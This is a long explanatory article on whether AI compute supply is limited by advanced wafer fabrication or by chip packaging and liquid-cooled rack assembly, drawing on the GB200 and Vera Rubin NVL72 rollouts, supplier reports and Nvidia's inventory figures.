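# What limits the supply of AI compute: rack assembly and chip packaging, or advanced wafer fabrication?

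## How does a wafer become a working AI rack, and what makes one step the bottleneck?

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, processors built for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Large buyers increasingly buy accelerators in rack-scale systems, which are cabinets where dozens of them share wiring, power and liquid cooling and work as one machine. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs).

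Demand for AI racks exceeds supply, and people in the industry disagree about why. Some blame the late manufacturing steps, where firms package the chips and assemble racks from many parts. Others say the scarce inputs are advanced silicon and the lithography machines used to make it. How fast compute can grow depends on which explanation is right, because a new chip factory takes two to three years to build.

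### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory (a "fab") prints many copies of a processor on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for nearly all leading accelerators, and most of those that entered production in 2026 use its 3-nanometre processes, the N3 family. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the work on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light. A scanner then exposes it to the pattern of a mask, in effect a stencil for one layer of the design, which must line up precisely with the layers beneath. Other machines deposit material, etch it away and clean the surface. An N3 wafer goes through this cycle about 70 times, and about 20 of those rounds need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

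Turning raw silicon into a finished wafer takes months. A commenter in the forum thread *Leading Edge Foundry Node advances (TSMC, Samsung Foundry, Intel)* says it takes 14 weeks on N2, the process after N3. That is a weak source, but the figure fits what TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said when N3 was new. In remarks SemiAnalysis reported at the time, Wei said mass production in the second half of 2022 would bring revenue only in the first quarter of 2023 because the wafers take so long to make.

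Manufacturers then test the wafer and cut it into dies (the individual chips). Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip production and its inputs, allows one to four weeks for this. On advanced processes, typically 50% to 85% of dies pass. The share falls as dies get bigger, which is a problem for accelerators because their dies are large.

The good dies then go to advanced packaging, usually TSMC's CoWoS, which joins processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through very dense wiring so that they work as a single unit. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and must arrive before packaging can begin. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks in Epoch AI's model. The group assumes ten weeks from finished wafer to shipped accelerator, with a range of eight to fourteen. If the estimate of 14 weeks for the wafer is roughly right, an accelerator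 takes close to half a year to make, before it is mounted on a board.

### From accelerator to running rack

Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do most of the next steps. They mount accelerators and CPUs on circuit boards, build the boards into trays with cooling and power connections, slide the trays into a rack and connect them. The industry numbers these stages. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, level 10 ends with a server that can start its operating system, level 11 with a fully cabled rack, and level 12 with a cluster of connected racks. Each level has its own tests to catch faults before the next one begins.

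The rack tests cover more than the server tests do. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, ASUS checks the nodes and then the links between GPUs, the power delivery and the liquid cooling of the whole rack. Supermicro, another server maker, puts the full rack through a "burn-in", a long run under load meant to make weak parts fail in the factory. It then delivers the rack and sets it up at the customer's site, where the cloud operator connects it to power, coolant and network and tests it again.

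Companies report short times for these steps. In July 2026 NVIDIA said that removing the cables, hoses and fans from the Vera Rubin compute tray had cut its assembly time from hours to one minute. On June 1 CoreWeave (2026) announced that it was the first cloud provider to have a Vera Rubin rack, built on Dell servers, running and validated. According to Mentat's news digest *Six hours off the truck*, that rack passed NVIDIA's diagnostics about six and a half hours after it arrived, but full validation of such a system takes 147 hours, just over six days.

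These are best cases. CoreWeave and Nvidia had spent months engineering that first rack together, and a tray takes one minute only if all its modules have already arrived. Still, if a rack works and has all its parts, steps like these take days, while its silicon took months to make.

The damage from a fault also depends on when it happens. The layers on a wafer are permanent, so if a machine ruins layer 50, TSMC has to start another wafer and wait out the whole cycle. A packaging failure is worse in one respect, because by then the dies are good and the memory is attached; Epoch AI's model counts both as scrap. Faults in a tray are easier to repair. Instrumental's *NVIDIA Case Study* lists typical ones as missing or mismatched parts, damaged thermal material and badly routed cables, which workers fix on the spot. Instrumental sells the inspection system described in the study, so it has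 an incentive to make repair look easy. But a worker with spare parts can fix these faults, and the GPUs usually survive them. A failed rack takes up labour, a second round of tests and space on the test floor, so enough failures can severely limit a rack factory's output without destroying much silicon.

### The smallest capacity sets the output

A simple model helps here. Every rack has to pass through every stage, so in the long run

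output = the smallest of the stage capacities,

provided that all the capacities are in the same units. Wafers per month and racks per week cannot be compared until somebody converts them. Epoch AI does it by dividing the number of accelerators by the dies per wafer, the die yield (the share of dies that pass) and the packaging yield. The same sum works in reverse. Take some invented round numbers: a wafer holds 60 large dies, 70% of them pass, each accelerator needs two, and 95% of packages survive. One wafer then gives 60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 × 0.95, or about 20 accelerators. A fab that finishes 1,000 such wafers a week can fill some 277 racks of 72, if the racks' other chips come from somewhere else.

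Suppose, then, that the logic wafers (wafers of processor dies) suffice for 100 racks a week, packaging can handle 80, and the server makers can assemble and test 120. Ten units of extra capacity have quite different effects depending on where they go:

| Investment | Wafers | Packaging | Rack assembly | Racks finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| 10 more at wafers | 110 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
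| 10 more at packaging | 100 | 90 | 120 | 90 |
| 10 more at rack assembly | 100 | 80 | 130 | 80 |

Packaging is the bottleneck, meaning that adding packaging capacity raises final output, while adding capacity at other steps does not. Once packaging capacity reaches 100, it matches wafer capacity, and expanding either one alone does not raise output. If packaging capacity rises to 110, wafers become the bottleneck, even though fab capacity hasn't changed. A claim that packaging is the bottleneck therefore needs a date. Patel lists packaging as the first constraint, followed by power and data centres, then chips again.

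TSMC's N3 lines make phone and PC processors as well as AI chips, so the model's wafer capacity should include only the share that goes to AI. TSMC can raise that share without building anything by allocating fewer wafers to a phone maker.

### Four different troubles with one name

People use "bottleneck" for at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

A lasting capacity limit is the kind of bottleneck that fits the model. The stage works properly, but it is full and takes a long time to expand. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) describe N3 as such a case in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, because TSMC has no spare cleanroom space and must construct buildings before it can install more machines. According to the transcript of its January earnings call, TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026 (TSMC, 2026). Wei told analysts on the call that this money would add almost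 nothing to supply that year and a little in 2027, with the real increase coming in 2028 and 2029.

Unlike a lasting bottleneck, a start-up delay ends once a late or slow-starting product reaches volume. CoreWeave writes that every generation means re-engineering power, cooling, networking and software from the rack up. The company received its first Vera Rubin rack at the end of May 2026, and mass shipments were due to start in September. Lee (2026) found in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* that Taiwan's server makers filled the gap with the previous Nvidia generation, servers for Google's and Amazon's own chips, and ordinary servers. The article covers the suppliers' revenue, not how much compute arrived late, but it suggests that a late product need not leave the factories idle.

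The effect of a delay on total output depends on which step is delayed. If rack assembly in the example above stops for 12 weeks while wafer production and packaging continue, accelerators for 960 racks pile up. When assembly resumes, it can build 120 racks a week while accelerators arrive for only 80, so it clears the backlog in 24 weeks and total output catches up. If packaging stops for 12 weeks instead, those 960 racks are permanently lost because packaging has no spare capacity to make up the shortfall.

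A single missing component can also stop a rack from shipping, however cheap the component is. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*, from December 4, 2026, reports that Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, is short of wafers. Broadcom also names optical components and printed circuit boards as limits, and these can hold up finished output even when the chips are available. Some of these shortages end as soon as a buyer approves a second supplier. If every supplier is fully booked for years, the shortage is a capacity limit in the industry that makes the component.

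The last case is low yield, where the stage has enough machines but too much of what they make fails. The packaging variant that Nvidia adopted for its Blackwell chips began with poor yields, and by Epoch AI's account a changed mask had resolved the problem by late 2024. The fix required no new building. Yield also breaks the simple model, because a stage that isn't the bottleneck can still reduce output by wasting what the bottleneck produces. Suppose wafer supply limits output to 100 racks a week, and packaging can take in enough for 120 but loses a tenth of what it handles. Output is then 90. More packaging machines would change nothing, but raising the packaging yield to 95% would lift output to 95, because fewer of the scarce dies would be discarded.

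Sometimes "bottleneck" means none of these. Zhou (2026) points out in *Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In* that a Vera Rubin rack draws over 190 kilowatts, while air can carry away only 20 to 30. The rack therefore needs liquid cooling, but showing that factories make too few pumps, valves and cold plates would take separate evidence.

### How to recognise the real one

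Nobody outside these companies can see all the capacities, so the argument has to run on symptoms.

Unfinished stock should build up in front of the bottleneck. If rack assembly is the limit, packaged accelerators sit in warehouses, and if wafer fabrication is the limit, packaging lines and server makers wait for work. Some stock is normal, though. A process that takes eight weeks always has eight weeks' worth of goods inside it, so only growth beyond that can indicate a bottleneck. Stock can also pile up for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. Nvidia held around 700,000 of its older H200 GPUs at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, and it probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once exports were approved.

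The equipment at the bottleneck should also be running at full capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 use to exceed 100% of its official capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC gets extra wafers from its lines and moves some process layers to other fabs. Full use is necessary for a bottleneck but does not prove one. Chiam and colleagues also say that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expects, to avoid wasting money on lines with no dies to package. A packaging plant sized this way will look just as full as the fab that supplies it.

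Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC's N3 and N2 wafer processes and its CoWoS packaging were all short, that Nvidia and Apple dominated the supply, and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had obtained more N3 capacity. This is good evidence that the shortage is somewhere inside TSMC, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether wafers or packaging are the bottleneck, because TSMC sells both and was rationing both.

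The best test of whether a stage is the bottleneck is to expand it and see whether final output rises. This is close to the definition of a bottleneck, and it is the hardest sign to fake. Extra rack assembly should increase deliveries within weeks, but testing wafer supply takes longer, because a finished wafer takes about ten weeks to become an accelerator and a new fab takes years to produce that wafer. Firms also tend to expand several stages at once, which makes it harder to tell which expansion raised output.

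### The two claims

The case that packaging and rack assembly are the bottleneck starts from the fact that a die is no use until it is packaged and installed in a rack. When demand for AI chips took off, fabs already existed, and TSMC could switch lines from phone and PC chips to accelerators. Packaging on this scale and liquid-cooled racks had to start almost from nothing. By NVIDIA's count, Vera Rubin draws on more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, and a problem at any of them can delay the system. SemiAnalysis finds that rack integration has become harder as designers push every component to its limit. New designs also arrive before the industry has fully mastered assembling the last one. This argument can hold even if wafers are scarce, as long as an extra wafer today would end up waiting at a later step.

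The case for wafer fabrication as the bottleneck rests mostly on how long it takes to expand. Patel grants that packaging, power and data centres have each been the constraint, but says these industries are simpler and have shorter lead times. Amazon, for example, has built data centres in as little as eight months. Buyers short of packaging can also go to other firms, such as ASE and Amkor, or use a rival method from Intel. On this view, shortages in the later steps clear up one after another, leaving fabrication as the limit because it takes the longest to expand. Patel adds that AI chipmakers can no longer get many more wafers by taking capacity from phones and PCs, because little of that capacity is left. Expanding fabrication also depends on ASML, whose output of EUV scanners grows slowly.

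Wei's remarks from January are the most direct testimony on this side. Cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should not worry about the rest. He checked on power equipment, racks and cooling anyway, and reported "so far, so good". This testimony deserves some discount, because a customer who wants more wafers will naturally tell the wafer supplier that wafers are the problem, and a check by TSMC's chief executive is not an audit of several hundred parts factories. However, a supplier gains little by telling investors that it is delaying its own customers. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported that in June Wei was still saying the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck", and that he conceded demand had outstripped what it could supply.

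Packaging has features of both wafer fabrication and the later steps. Like the later steps, it begins only when the wafer is finished, and firms other than the fab can do it. But TSMC does most of it, a failure destroys good silicon, and its capacity has little to do with how many racks Foxconn can test in a week. It needs to be judged separately, because a shortage of CoWoS packaging is not evidence that racks are hard to build.

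## Why might a liquid-cooled rack be harder to supply than the chips inside it?

An NVL72 rack is about 60 centimetres wide and 2.2 metres tall. The first version to ship in volume was the GB200 NVL72, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The GB300 is an update of it, and Vera Rubin is the next generation. All three share the same basic layout.

### What is in the rack

The rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, each about 44 millimetres high. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a set of slides by an Nvidia engineer, shows the switch trays in the middle of the stack, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other. Each GB200 compute tray has two circuit boards, each with one CPU and two GPUs. The switch trays connect the rack's 72 GPUs, so any GPU can send data to any other through a single switch.

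Copper cables at the back of the rack connect the trays. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) calculate in *GB200 Hardware Architecture* that a rack of 72 GPUs needs 5,184 of them. Each GPU communicates at 7,200 gigabits per second in each direction, and one cable carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, so each GPU needs 36 cables for sending and 36 for receiving. Optical links would have required 648 transceivers, which draw about 19 kilowatts and cost about $550,000 per rack. Copper is cheaper and more reliable, but at these speeds it only works over short distances, so the trays have to sit close together. This density causes most of the rack's other difficulties.

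A worker slides each tray in on rails, and its connectors for data, power and coolant engage at the back, where the worker can't see them. The design NVIDIA published in 2024 adds over 100 pounds of steel to the frame to withstand the force of all these connections, which totals 6,000 pounds.

Power shelves in the rack convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it into the busbar, a thick copper bar that every tray clips onto. Because the voltage is so low, a rack that draws 220 kilowatts needs a very large current, 220,000 ÷ 50 = 4,400 amperes. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that the new busbar can carry over 5,000 amperes and needs its own liquid cooling because the rack no longer has fans.

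Most of the figures below come from these two SemiAnalysis articles. The Blackwell weight is for the GB300 and comes from a vendor's page, *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* (Jackes, 2026). The Vera Rubin weight comes from Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* and is consistent with ASUS's figure of "roughly two tons".

| | GB200 / GB300 | Vera Rubin |
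|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 18 |
| Switch trays (switch chips) | 9 (18) | 9 (36) |
| Copper cables between trays | 5,184 | about the same |
| Rack power | 120–140 kW | 180–220 kW |
| Compute tray cooling | 85% liquid, 15% air | 100% liquid |
| Busbar capacity | 2,900 A | over 5,000 A |
| Weight | about 1.4 tonnes | about 1.8 tonnes |

Particle.news's *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance Per Watt* reports that the rack has roughly 1.3 million components from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries. About 1,300 are microchips. Most of the rest are probably small standard parts that machines solder onto the boards by the thousand, so the number of suppliers is a better guide to the difficulty than the number of parts. NVIDIA counts 350 factory sites, which is more than the number of suppliers because one supplier can have several factories.

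Some of the difficulty has moved from assembly to materials. The cables inside the GB200 compute tray were easy to damage, and Chu and colleagues call them the major point of failure in assembly. The Vera Rubin tray has no cables; finished modules plug into an upright circuit board across its middle. Fast signals fade sooner in a circuit board than in a cable, so the new boards need smoother copper and better insulating cloth. Each rack also needs about 2.3 times as much high-grade board as a GB300 rack. For the longest routes, Nvidia first chose quartz cloth, which costs several times more than the best glass cloth and lowers the board makers' yield. By February it was considering going back to glass.

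### Why air cooling fails at this density

A coolant carries away heat according to

heat removed = volume flow × heat capacity per volume × temperature rise.

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms, while a cubic metre of water absorbs about 4,180. If the coolant can warm by 20 degrees as it passes through, an ordinary 12-kilowatt server rack needs half a cubic metre of air per second, which fans supply easily. A 120-kilowatt rack needs five cubic metres per second, which must pass through flat trays already full of boards and connectors. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so moving ten times the air through the same openings would take about a thousand times the power. Water could cool the 120-kilowatt rack at a flow of 1.4 litres per second.

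Air is also bad at taking heat from the chip. A heat sink makes up for this with a large area of metal fins, but a 44-millimetre tray has no room for tall fins. A Rubin GPU gives off up to 2,300 watts, about as much as an electric kettle, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for a Blackwell GPU.

Zhou puts the practical limit for an air-cooled rack at 20 to 30 kilowatts, while Patel and colleagues say air-cooled racks of H100s, the GPUs before Blackwell, typically go up to about 40. The GB200 rack is far above both figures. In HPE's version, according to Zhou, liquid removes 115 of the rack's 132 kilowatts of heat and fans remove the other 17.

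### How the heat gets out

In a Vera Rubin rack, heat passes from the die into a metal lid, then through a thin layer of liquid metal into the cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. Nvidia gold-plates the surfaces that touch the liquid metal, which would otherwise corrode them. The channels inside the cold plate are 100 micrometres apart, down from 150 in the previous generation. Closer channels give the coolant more surface to take heat from, but they are harder to machine.

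The warm coolant flows from the cold plate into a manifold, a pipe with many branches, and leaves the tray through a coupling at the back. A larger manifold collects the coolant from all the trays and carries it to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU contains pumps and a heat exchanger, where the coolant passes its heat to a separate loop of facility water without mixing with it. Keeping the loops separate protects the cold plate's narrow channels from dirt in the building's pipes. The facility water then releases the heat outdoors, with or without a chiller.

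Vera Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, which lets many sites save electricity by doing without chillers, but coolant this warm has to flow faster. Chu and colleagues expect it to return at up to 65°C, a rise of 20 degrees, so a 220-kilowatt rack needs about 2.6 litres per second. Coolant arriving at 25°C could warm by 40 degrees, so half the flow would be enough. Chu and colleagues estimate that the flow has to rise 2 to 2.5 times from Blackwell, and they expect this to require larger couplings, new manifolds and bigger pumps. Suppliers therefore can't make the parts just by running their Blackwell production lines for longer.

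One CDU serves around ten GB200 racks. Operators want to keep that ratio as racks get hotter, so CDU capacity has to grow from at most about 2 megawatts today to between 3 and 6.

### Why couplings leak

Technicians need to pull a tray out without draining the rack, so every tray connects through quick-disconnect couplings, whose valves close when the two halves separate. Each tray needs one coupling for incoming coolant and one for outgoing, which makes 54 for 27 trays. The Vera Rubin compute tray also has smaller couplings inside, where the modules plug into its manifold. If each of the two main boards and each of the two pairs of network modules has an inlet and an outlet, that adds eight couplings per compute tray, or 144 per rack. On that count, the redesign that removed the tray's cables left each rack with about 200 couplings, not counting those on the smaller modules.

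Zhou writes that a coupling must disconnect under pressure more than 5,000 times without losing a drop. A scratch or a speck of dirt is enough to ruin the seal. Poor alignment can also ruin it by pressing harder on one side, and the couplings meet behind the tray, where nobody can see them. NVIDIA addressed the alignment problem with a floating mount that lets the coupling shift slightly until it fits.

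Pressure changes make this worse. When GPUs start or finish a heavy job, the CDU changes its pump speed and valve settings to follow the heat. If a valve closes quickly, the moving liquid has to stop, and its momentum becomes a pressure wave known as water hammer. The textbook formula for the worst case is

pressure rise = density × speed of sound in the liquid × change in flow speed.

If water flowing at one metre per second in a stiff pipe stops abruptly, this gives a pressure rise of 1,000 × 1,400 × 1 pascals, or 14 bar. The rack's cooling loop has a maximum operating pressure of 5 bar and must not burst below 15 bar. Flexible hoses and slower valves keep the actual pressure waves far smaller, but the seals have to withstand them repeatedly while expanding and shrinking with temperature.

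Leaking coolant can destroy a live circuit board. Suppliers had to fix leaks and other faults before GB200 production could speed up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*.

### The argument from many parts

People who work on these racks describe them as the limit. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) quotes Nvidia's Joe DeLaere as saying in October 2026 that the real bottleneck was "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories". Nvidia uses "AI factory" to mean a whole data centre, though, so his remark covers buildings and power as well as racks. Shedletsky, Instrumental's chief executive, is more specific in *Instrumental Taps AI and Accelerated Computing to Speed Server Production With NVIDIA*, calling the ability to manufacture AI servers and racks at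 scale "a critical bottleneck". Neither statement comes with figures that compare racks with wafers, so the case has to rest on the reasoning behind them, which has three premises.

A rack needs almost every one of its parts, and buyers have little freedom to substitute others. Nvidia designs the chips, power delivery and cooling as one system. In the Vera Rubin compute tray, customers can change only the power, management and front-end network modules, and the replacements must still fit Nvidia's dimensions.

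A rack needs parts from many suppliers, and a late delivery from any one of them can delay the whole rack. Suppose that 80 suppliers each deliver on time in 99% of weeks, independently of one another. All 80 are on time in only 45% of weeks (0.99^80). If each delivers on time in 99.9% of weeks, the figure rises to 92%. A few weeks' stock of every part makes most of these delays harmless, so they matter most at the start of a new generation, when nobody has any stock yet.

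*One fault stops the whole rack.* ASUS, for example, does not let a system move to the next stage of testing until it has passed every item in the current one. If each of the 27 trays works with probability p, and the faults are independent, then

chance that all 27 work = p^27.

With p = 0.98, a rack passes its first test 58% of the time, and with p = 0.995 it passes 87% of the time. Small improvements in tray quality therefore have a large effect on racks. But not every part has to work for the rack to run. Vera Rubin's reference design has four power shelves of 110 kilowatts each, which together supply twice the rack's maximum draw, so one shelf can fail without stopping the rack.

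### The reply

The 58% is the chance that all 27 trays in a rack work on the first attempt. On average, 27 × 0.02 = 0.54 trays per rack are faulty. When one tray is faulty, a worker replaces it and keeps the other 26. The factory has to build about 27.6 trays on average to get 27 working ones, so it loses 2% of its trays rather than 42% of its racks.

Testing each tray before it enters a rack also lowers the share of faulty trays used in the formula. If the test catches nine out of ten faulty trays, that share falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and 95% of racks have 27 working trays at the first attempt. Testing single trays can't find faults that only appear once the trays are together, such as a poor connection to the copper cables or a coupling that didn't seat, so the argument that having many parts makes a fault likely is strongest for these.

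Failures use up room on the test floor. If a full rack test finds every bad tray at once, and workers replace them all and run the test again, a rack needs 1.43 tests on average at p = 0.98 and 1.13 at p = 0.995. The better trays let the same floor finish about 27% more racks. This helps a factory whose test floor is full, but the factory could get the same result by enlarging the floor.

How large it must be depends on how long each test takes, and reported times differ widely. NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* describes Dell building a GB200 rack, testing it, shipping it, testing it again at the customer's site and handing it over, all in 24 hours. Validating CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin rack took 147 hours, about six times as long. Shedletsky writes that Instrumental's system speeds up final builds by up to 14 days, which implies that some builds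 took more than two weeks.

If all of Dell's 24 hours went on testing, a company that makes 1,000 racks a week would have 143 under test at any moment. At 190 kilowatts each, they would draw 27 megawatts. With a 147-hour test, it would have 875 racks under test, drawing 166 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Probably no factory tests every rack for that long, since CoreWeave's was the first of its kind. Still, a rack factory needs a lot of electricity and cooling as well as workers, and that could slow its expansion where the grid has no spare capacity.

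Most of the parts have several makers. For Vera Rubin, Chu and colleagues name five suppliers of cold plates (AVC, Delta, Boyd, CoolIT and Auras) and four of couplings (Colder Products, Danfoss, Staubli and Parker Hannifin). The cables and connectors that link the GB200's GPUs came from three suppliers. Zhou, however, writes that a small group has long monopolised the high-end market for cold plates, CDUs and couplings. Both descriptions can be right, because four makers are few if each one's parts need months of approval. Supply is still less concentrated than for EUV scanners, which only one company makes. In October 2026 Nvidia also gave its Vera Rubin rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs, which makes it easier for new suppliers to build parts that fit.

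### How fast assembly can grow

Foxconn, the largest server maker, planned capacity for 20,000 GB200 racks in 2025, or about 385 a week, The Edge Singapore reported. In November 2025, chairman Young Liu said it could build nearly 1,000 AI racks a week, according to TrendForce. Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity* later reported a plan to reach 2,000 a week in the United States. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because "AI racks" may include racks simpler than the NVL72, and capacity is not the same as output. Even so, they suggest that a server maker can double its capacity in about a year, while a new fab takes two to three years.

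Rack assembly is also much cheaper to expand. The Standard's *Foxconn Nvidia US14 billion Taiwan supercomputing cluster to be ready* reported that Liu put Foxconn's investment in AI at $2 billion to $3 billion a year. TSMC's budget for 2026 is around twenty times that. TSMC's budget also covers non-AI chips, and Foxconn is only one of several server makers, but adjusting for both would not close the gap.

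In July, *Server ODMs race to expand globally as parts shortages bite* (Lee, 2026) reported that other server makers were expanding in California, Texas, Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Taiwan. The shortages in the title point to a limit on this expansion, since a new assembly line can't raise output at a factory that is waiting for parts. New lines also need experienced workers. Shedletsky notes that quality often varies between sites because their tools, processes and operators differ, so a new plant may start with lower yields than the one it copies.

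The new designs have made assembly easier but reduced the number of firms that do it best. A full Vera Rubin rack takes about two hours to assemble, down from about two days, according to Hashrate Index. But only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can build its compute trays on automated lines, according to Chu and colleagues, whereas many firms assembled the Blackwell trays. Smaller firms can buy trays from those three or assemble them by hand, which is slower but still much easier than before. *AI server supply chain ramps up capital, talent, and capacity* (Lee, August 2026) describes the leading companies spending heavily on factories and staff, which makes it harder for other firms to compete.

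In November, *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Foxconn's manufacturing was fully booked through 2028, which is the best evidence that assembly might stay scarce. If server makers can double their capacity in a year, it seems odd that customers would reserve it two years ahead. They may expect the three automated producers to remain the only good option. But customers with long-term GPU orders also need somebody to put the chips into racks, so they will book Foxconn for the years when the chips are due, even if chips limit the number of racks.

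## Did rack problems hold back AI compute between 2024 and 2026?

Rack problems have clearly delayed AI compute once, when Nvidia launched the GB200 NVL72 in 2024 and 2025. Server makers then built the GB300 and Vera Rubin racks with much less trouble. It is still disputed whether Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, is late.

### How the GB200 slipped

Suppliers found coolant leaks in the GB200 before mass production began. Then, in November 2024, The Information reported that the GPUs overheated when 72 of them ran in one rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat*. The Information's sources said Nvidia had reconsidered the rack's design several times and told suppliers to make several changes. Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly worried about deploying their racks on time. Nvidia replied that design changes were a normal part of development,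 which leaves open whether they caused a delay.

The packaging flaw also delayed the chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the corrected version entered mass production only in late October 2024, with shipments due to start in late January 2025. The GB200 could not have shipped in large numbers before then even without rack problems, so the chip flaw caused part of its delay.

In *GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization* (December 2024), the market research firm TrendForce reported that Blackwell chip production was largely on plan, with few shipments in late 2024 and a gradual increase from the first quarter of 2025. The parts of the rack were further behind. TrendForce blamed the rack's heat, about twice that of the usual AI server rack of 2024, and the fast links between GPUs. It therefore moved its forecast for peak rack shipments to the second or third quarter of 2025. This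 is the best evidence that racks were slower than chips, although it is a forecast and not a count of racks.

*Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues with NVIDIA's GB200 AI Servers*, by Zuhair, reports that Taiwan's server makers told a Taiwanese business newspaper that the racks did not overheat and that production was on schedule. One asked, "How many times will the same rumor happen?" Zuhair also reported that Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were cutting their GB200 orders, and that some customers were choosing Nvidia's older Hopper generation instead.

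Neither side is fully reliable. The server makers could lose orders by admitting to a fault. Zuhair put Microsoft's original plan at more than 50,000 GB200 cabinets, two and a half times what Foxconn planned to build for all its customers in 2025. That figure may be a count of GPUs mistaken for a count of racks. But the denials look weaker in hindsight, because Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that suppliers had fixed overheating and faulty links between chips as well as the leaks.

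*Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that quick-connect couplings on GB200 racks leaked in data centres despite passing stress tests in the factory. Plumbing and water pressure vary from site to site, so a factory test can't reproduce every condition. Operators shut down the affected sections and tested widely for leaks, but kept installing racks. The article credits the trade newspaper DigiTimes, but a reader commented that they could not find the original, so the word "widespread" in its headline should be treated with caution. Such leaks reduce the compute that customers can use without reducing the number of racks shipped.

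### Did finished chips pile up?

If chips arrived as planned but racks did not, Nvidia could have used the chips in other servers, or the chips could have sat unused until racks were ready.

Some GPUs could go into servers other than the NVL72 rack. TrendForce expected the NVL72 to make up as much as 80% of deployments in 2025, which leaves at least 20% for other systems. Some customers reportedly chose Hopper servers, which are smaller and can be cooled with air. However, Nvidia supplied the GB200 board with the GPUs, CPU and memory already mounted, and a packaged GPU could go into another kind of server only before it was mounted on that board.

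If chips were waiting for racks, they should show up in somebody's inventory. Alpha Spread, a site that summarises company results, gives Nvidia's inventory as $11 billion in spring 2025 and $15 billion one quarter later. By autumn it had grown 32%, to about $20 billion. In July 2026, just before the Vera Rubin launch, it reached $32 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

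The increase looks large, but sales were growing too. Dividing inventory by the cost of the goods Nvidia sold in the same quarter shows how long the stock would last:

| Quarter ending | Inventory | Cost of goods sold | Stock would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $15 billion | about $13 billion | about 105 days |
| October 2025 | about $20 billion | about $15 billion | about 120 days |
| July 2026 | $32 billion | about $24 billion | about 120 days |

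Nvidia's four months of stock is unremarkable because an accelerator takes almost half a year to make. That level hardly changed between October 2025 and July 2026, even though Nvidia said it was stocking up for Vera Rubin. There is no sign that the company is accumulating chips because it lacks racks for them.

These figures reveal little about the first months of 2025, when GB200 racks were furthest behind. They also leave out boards that Nvidia had already sold to server makers, which normally count as Nvidia's revenue and the server maker's inventory, so a backlog at Foxconn or Quanta would, if anything, make Nvidia's accounts look better. Some chips probably did wait for racks in early 2025, but Nvidia's inventory can't show how many.

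### How much compute was late, and how much was lost?

A rough estimate is still possible. When a production ramp starts late but reaches the same final rate,

racks delayed = final weekly rate × weeks of delay.

At Foxconn's planned rate of about 385 GB200 racks a week, a one-quarter delay would hold back about 5,000 racks (385 × 13). Those racks would hold 360,000 GPUs and draw about 650 megawatts, at 130 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia said in August 2026 that each gigawatt of Blackwell-generation compute brought it about $25 billion in revenue. At that rate, the delayed racks would be worth roughly $16 billion to Nvidia, close to a third of its $51 billion in data centre revenue in the autumn quarter of 2025.

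The length of the delay is the least certain number here. Corrected chips could ship from late January. If a new rack takes three months to reach full production even without problems, shipments would have peaked in late April at the earliest, which is within TrendForce's revised window. In that case, the rack may have added no delay. If shipments peaked in September, it added about five months. Each month of delay amounts to about 120,000 GPUs at Foxconn's planned rate, plus those from other server makers.

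Few of these GPUs were permanently lost. According to TrendForce, chip production was largely on plan, so TSMC does not appear to have left production lines idle while it waited for racks. Server makers also had spare capacity to catch up. Foxconn reported in November 2025 that it could build nearly 1,000 racks a week. At that rate, with chips still arriving for 385 racks a week, it could have cleared a backlog of 5,000 racks in as little as eight weeks.

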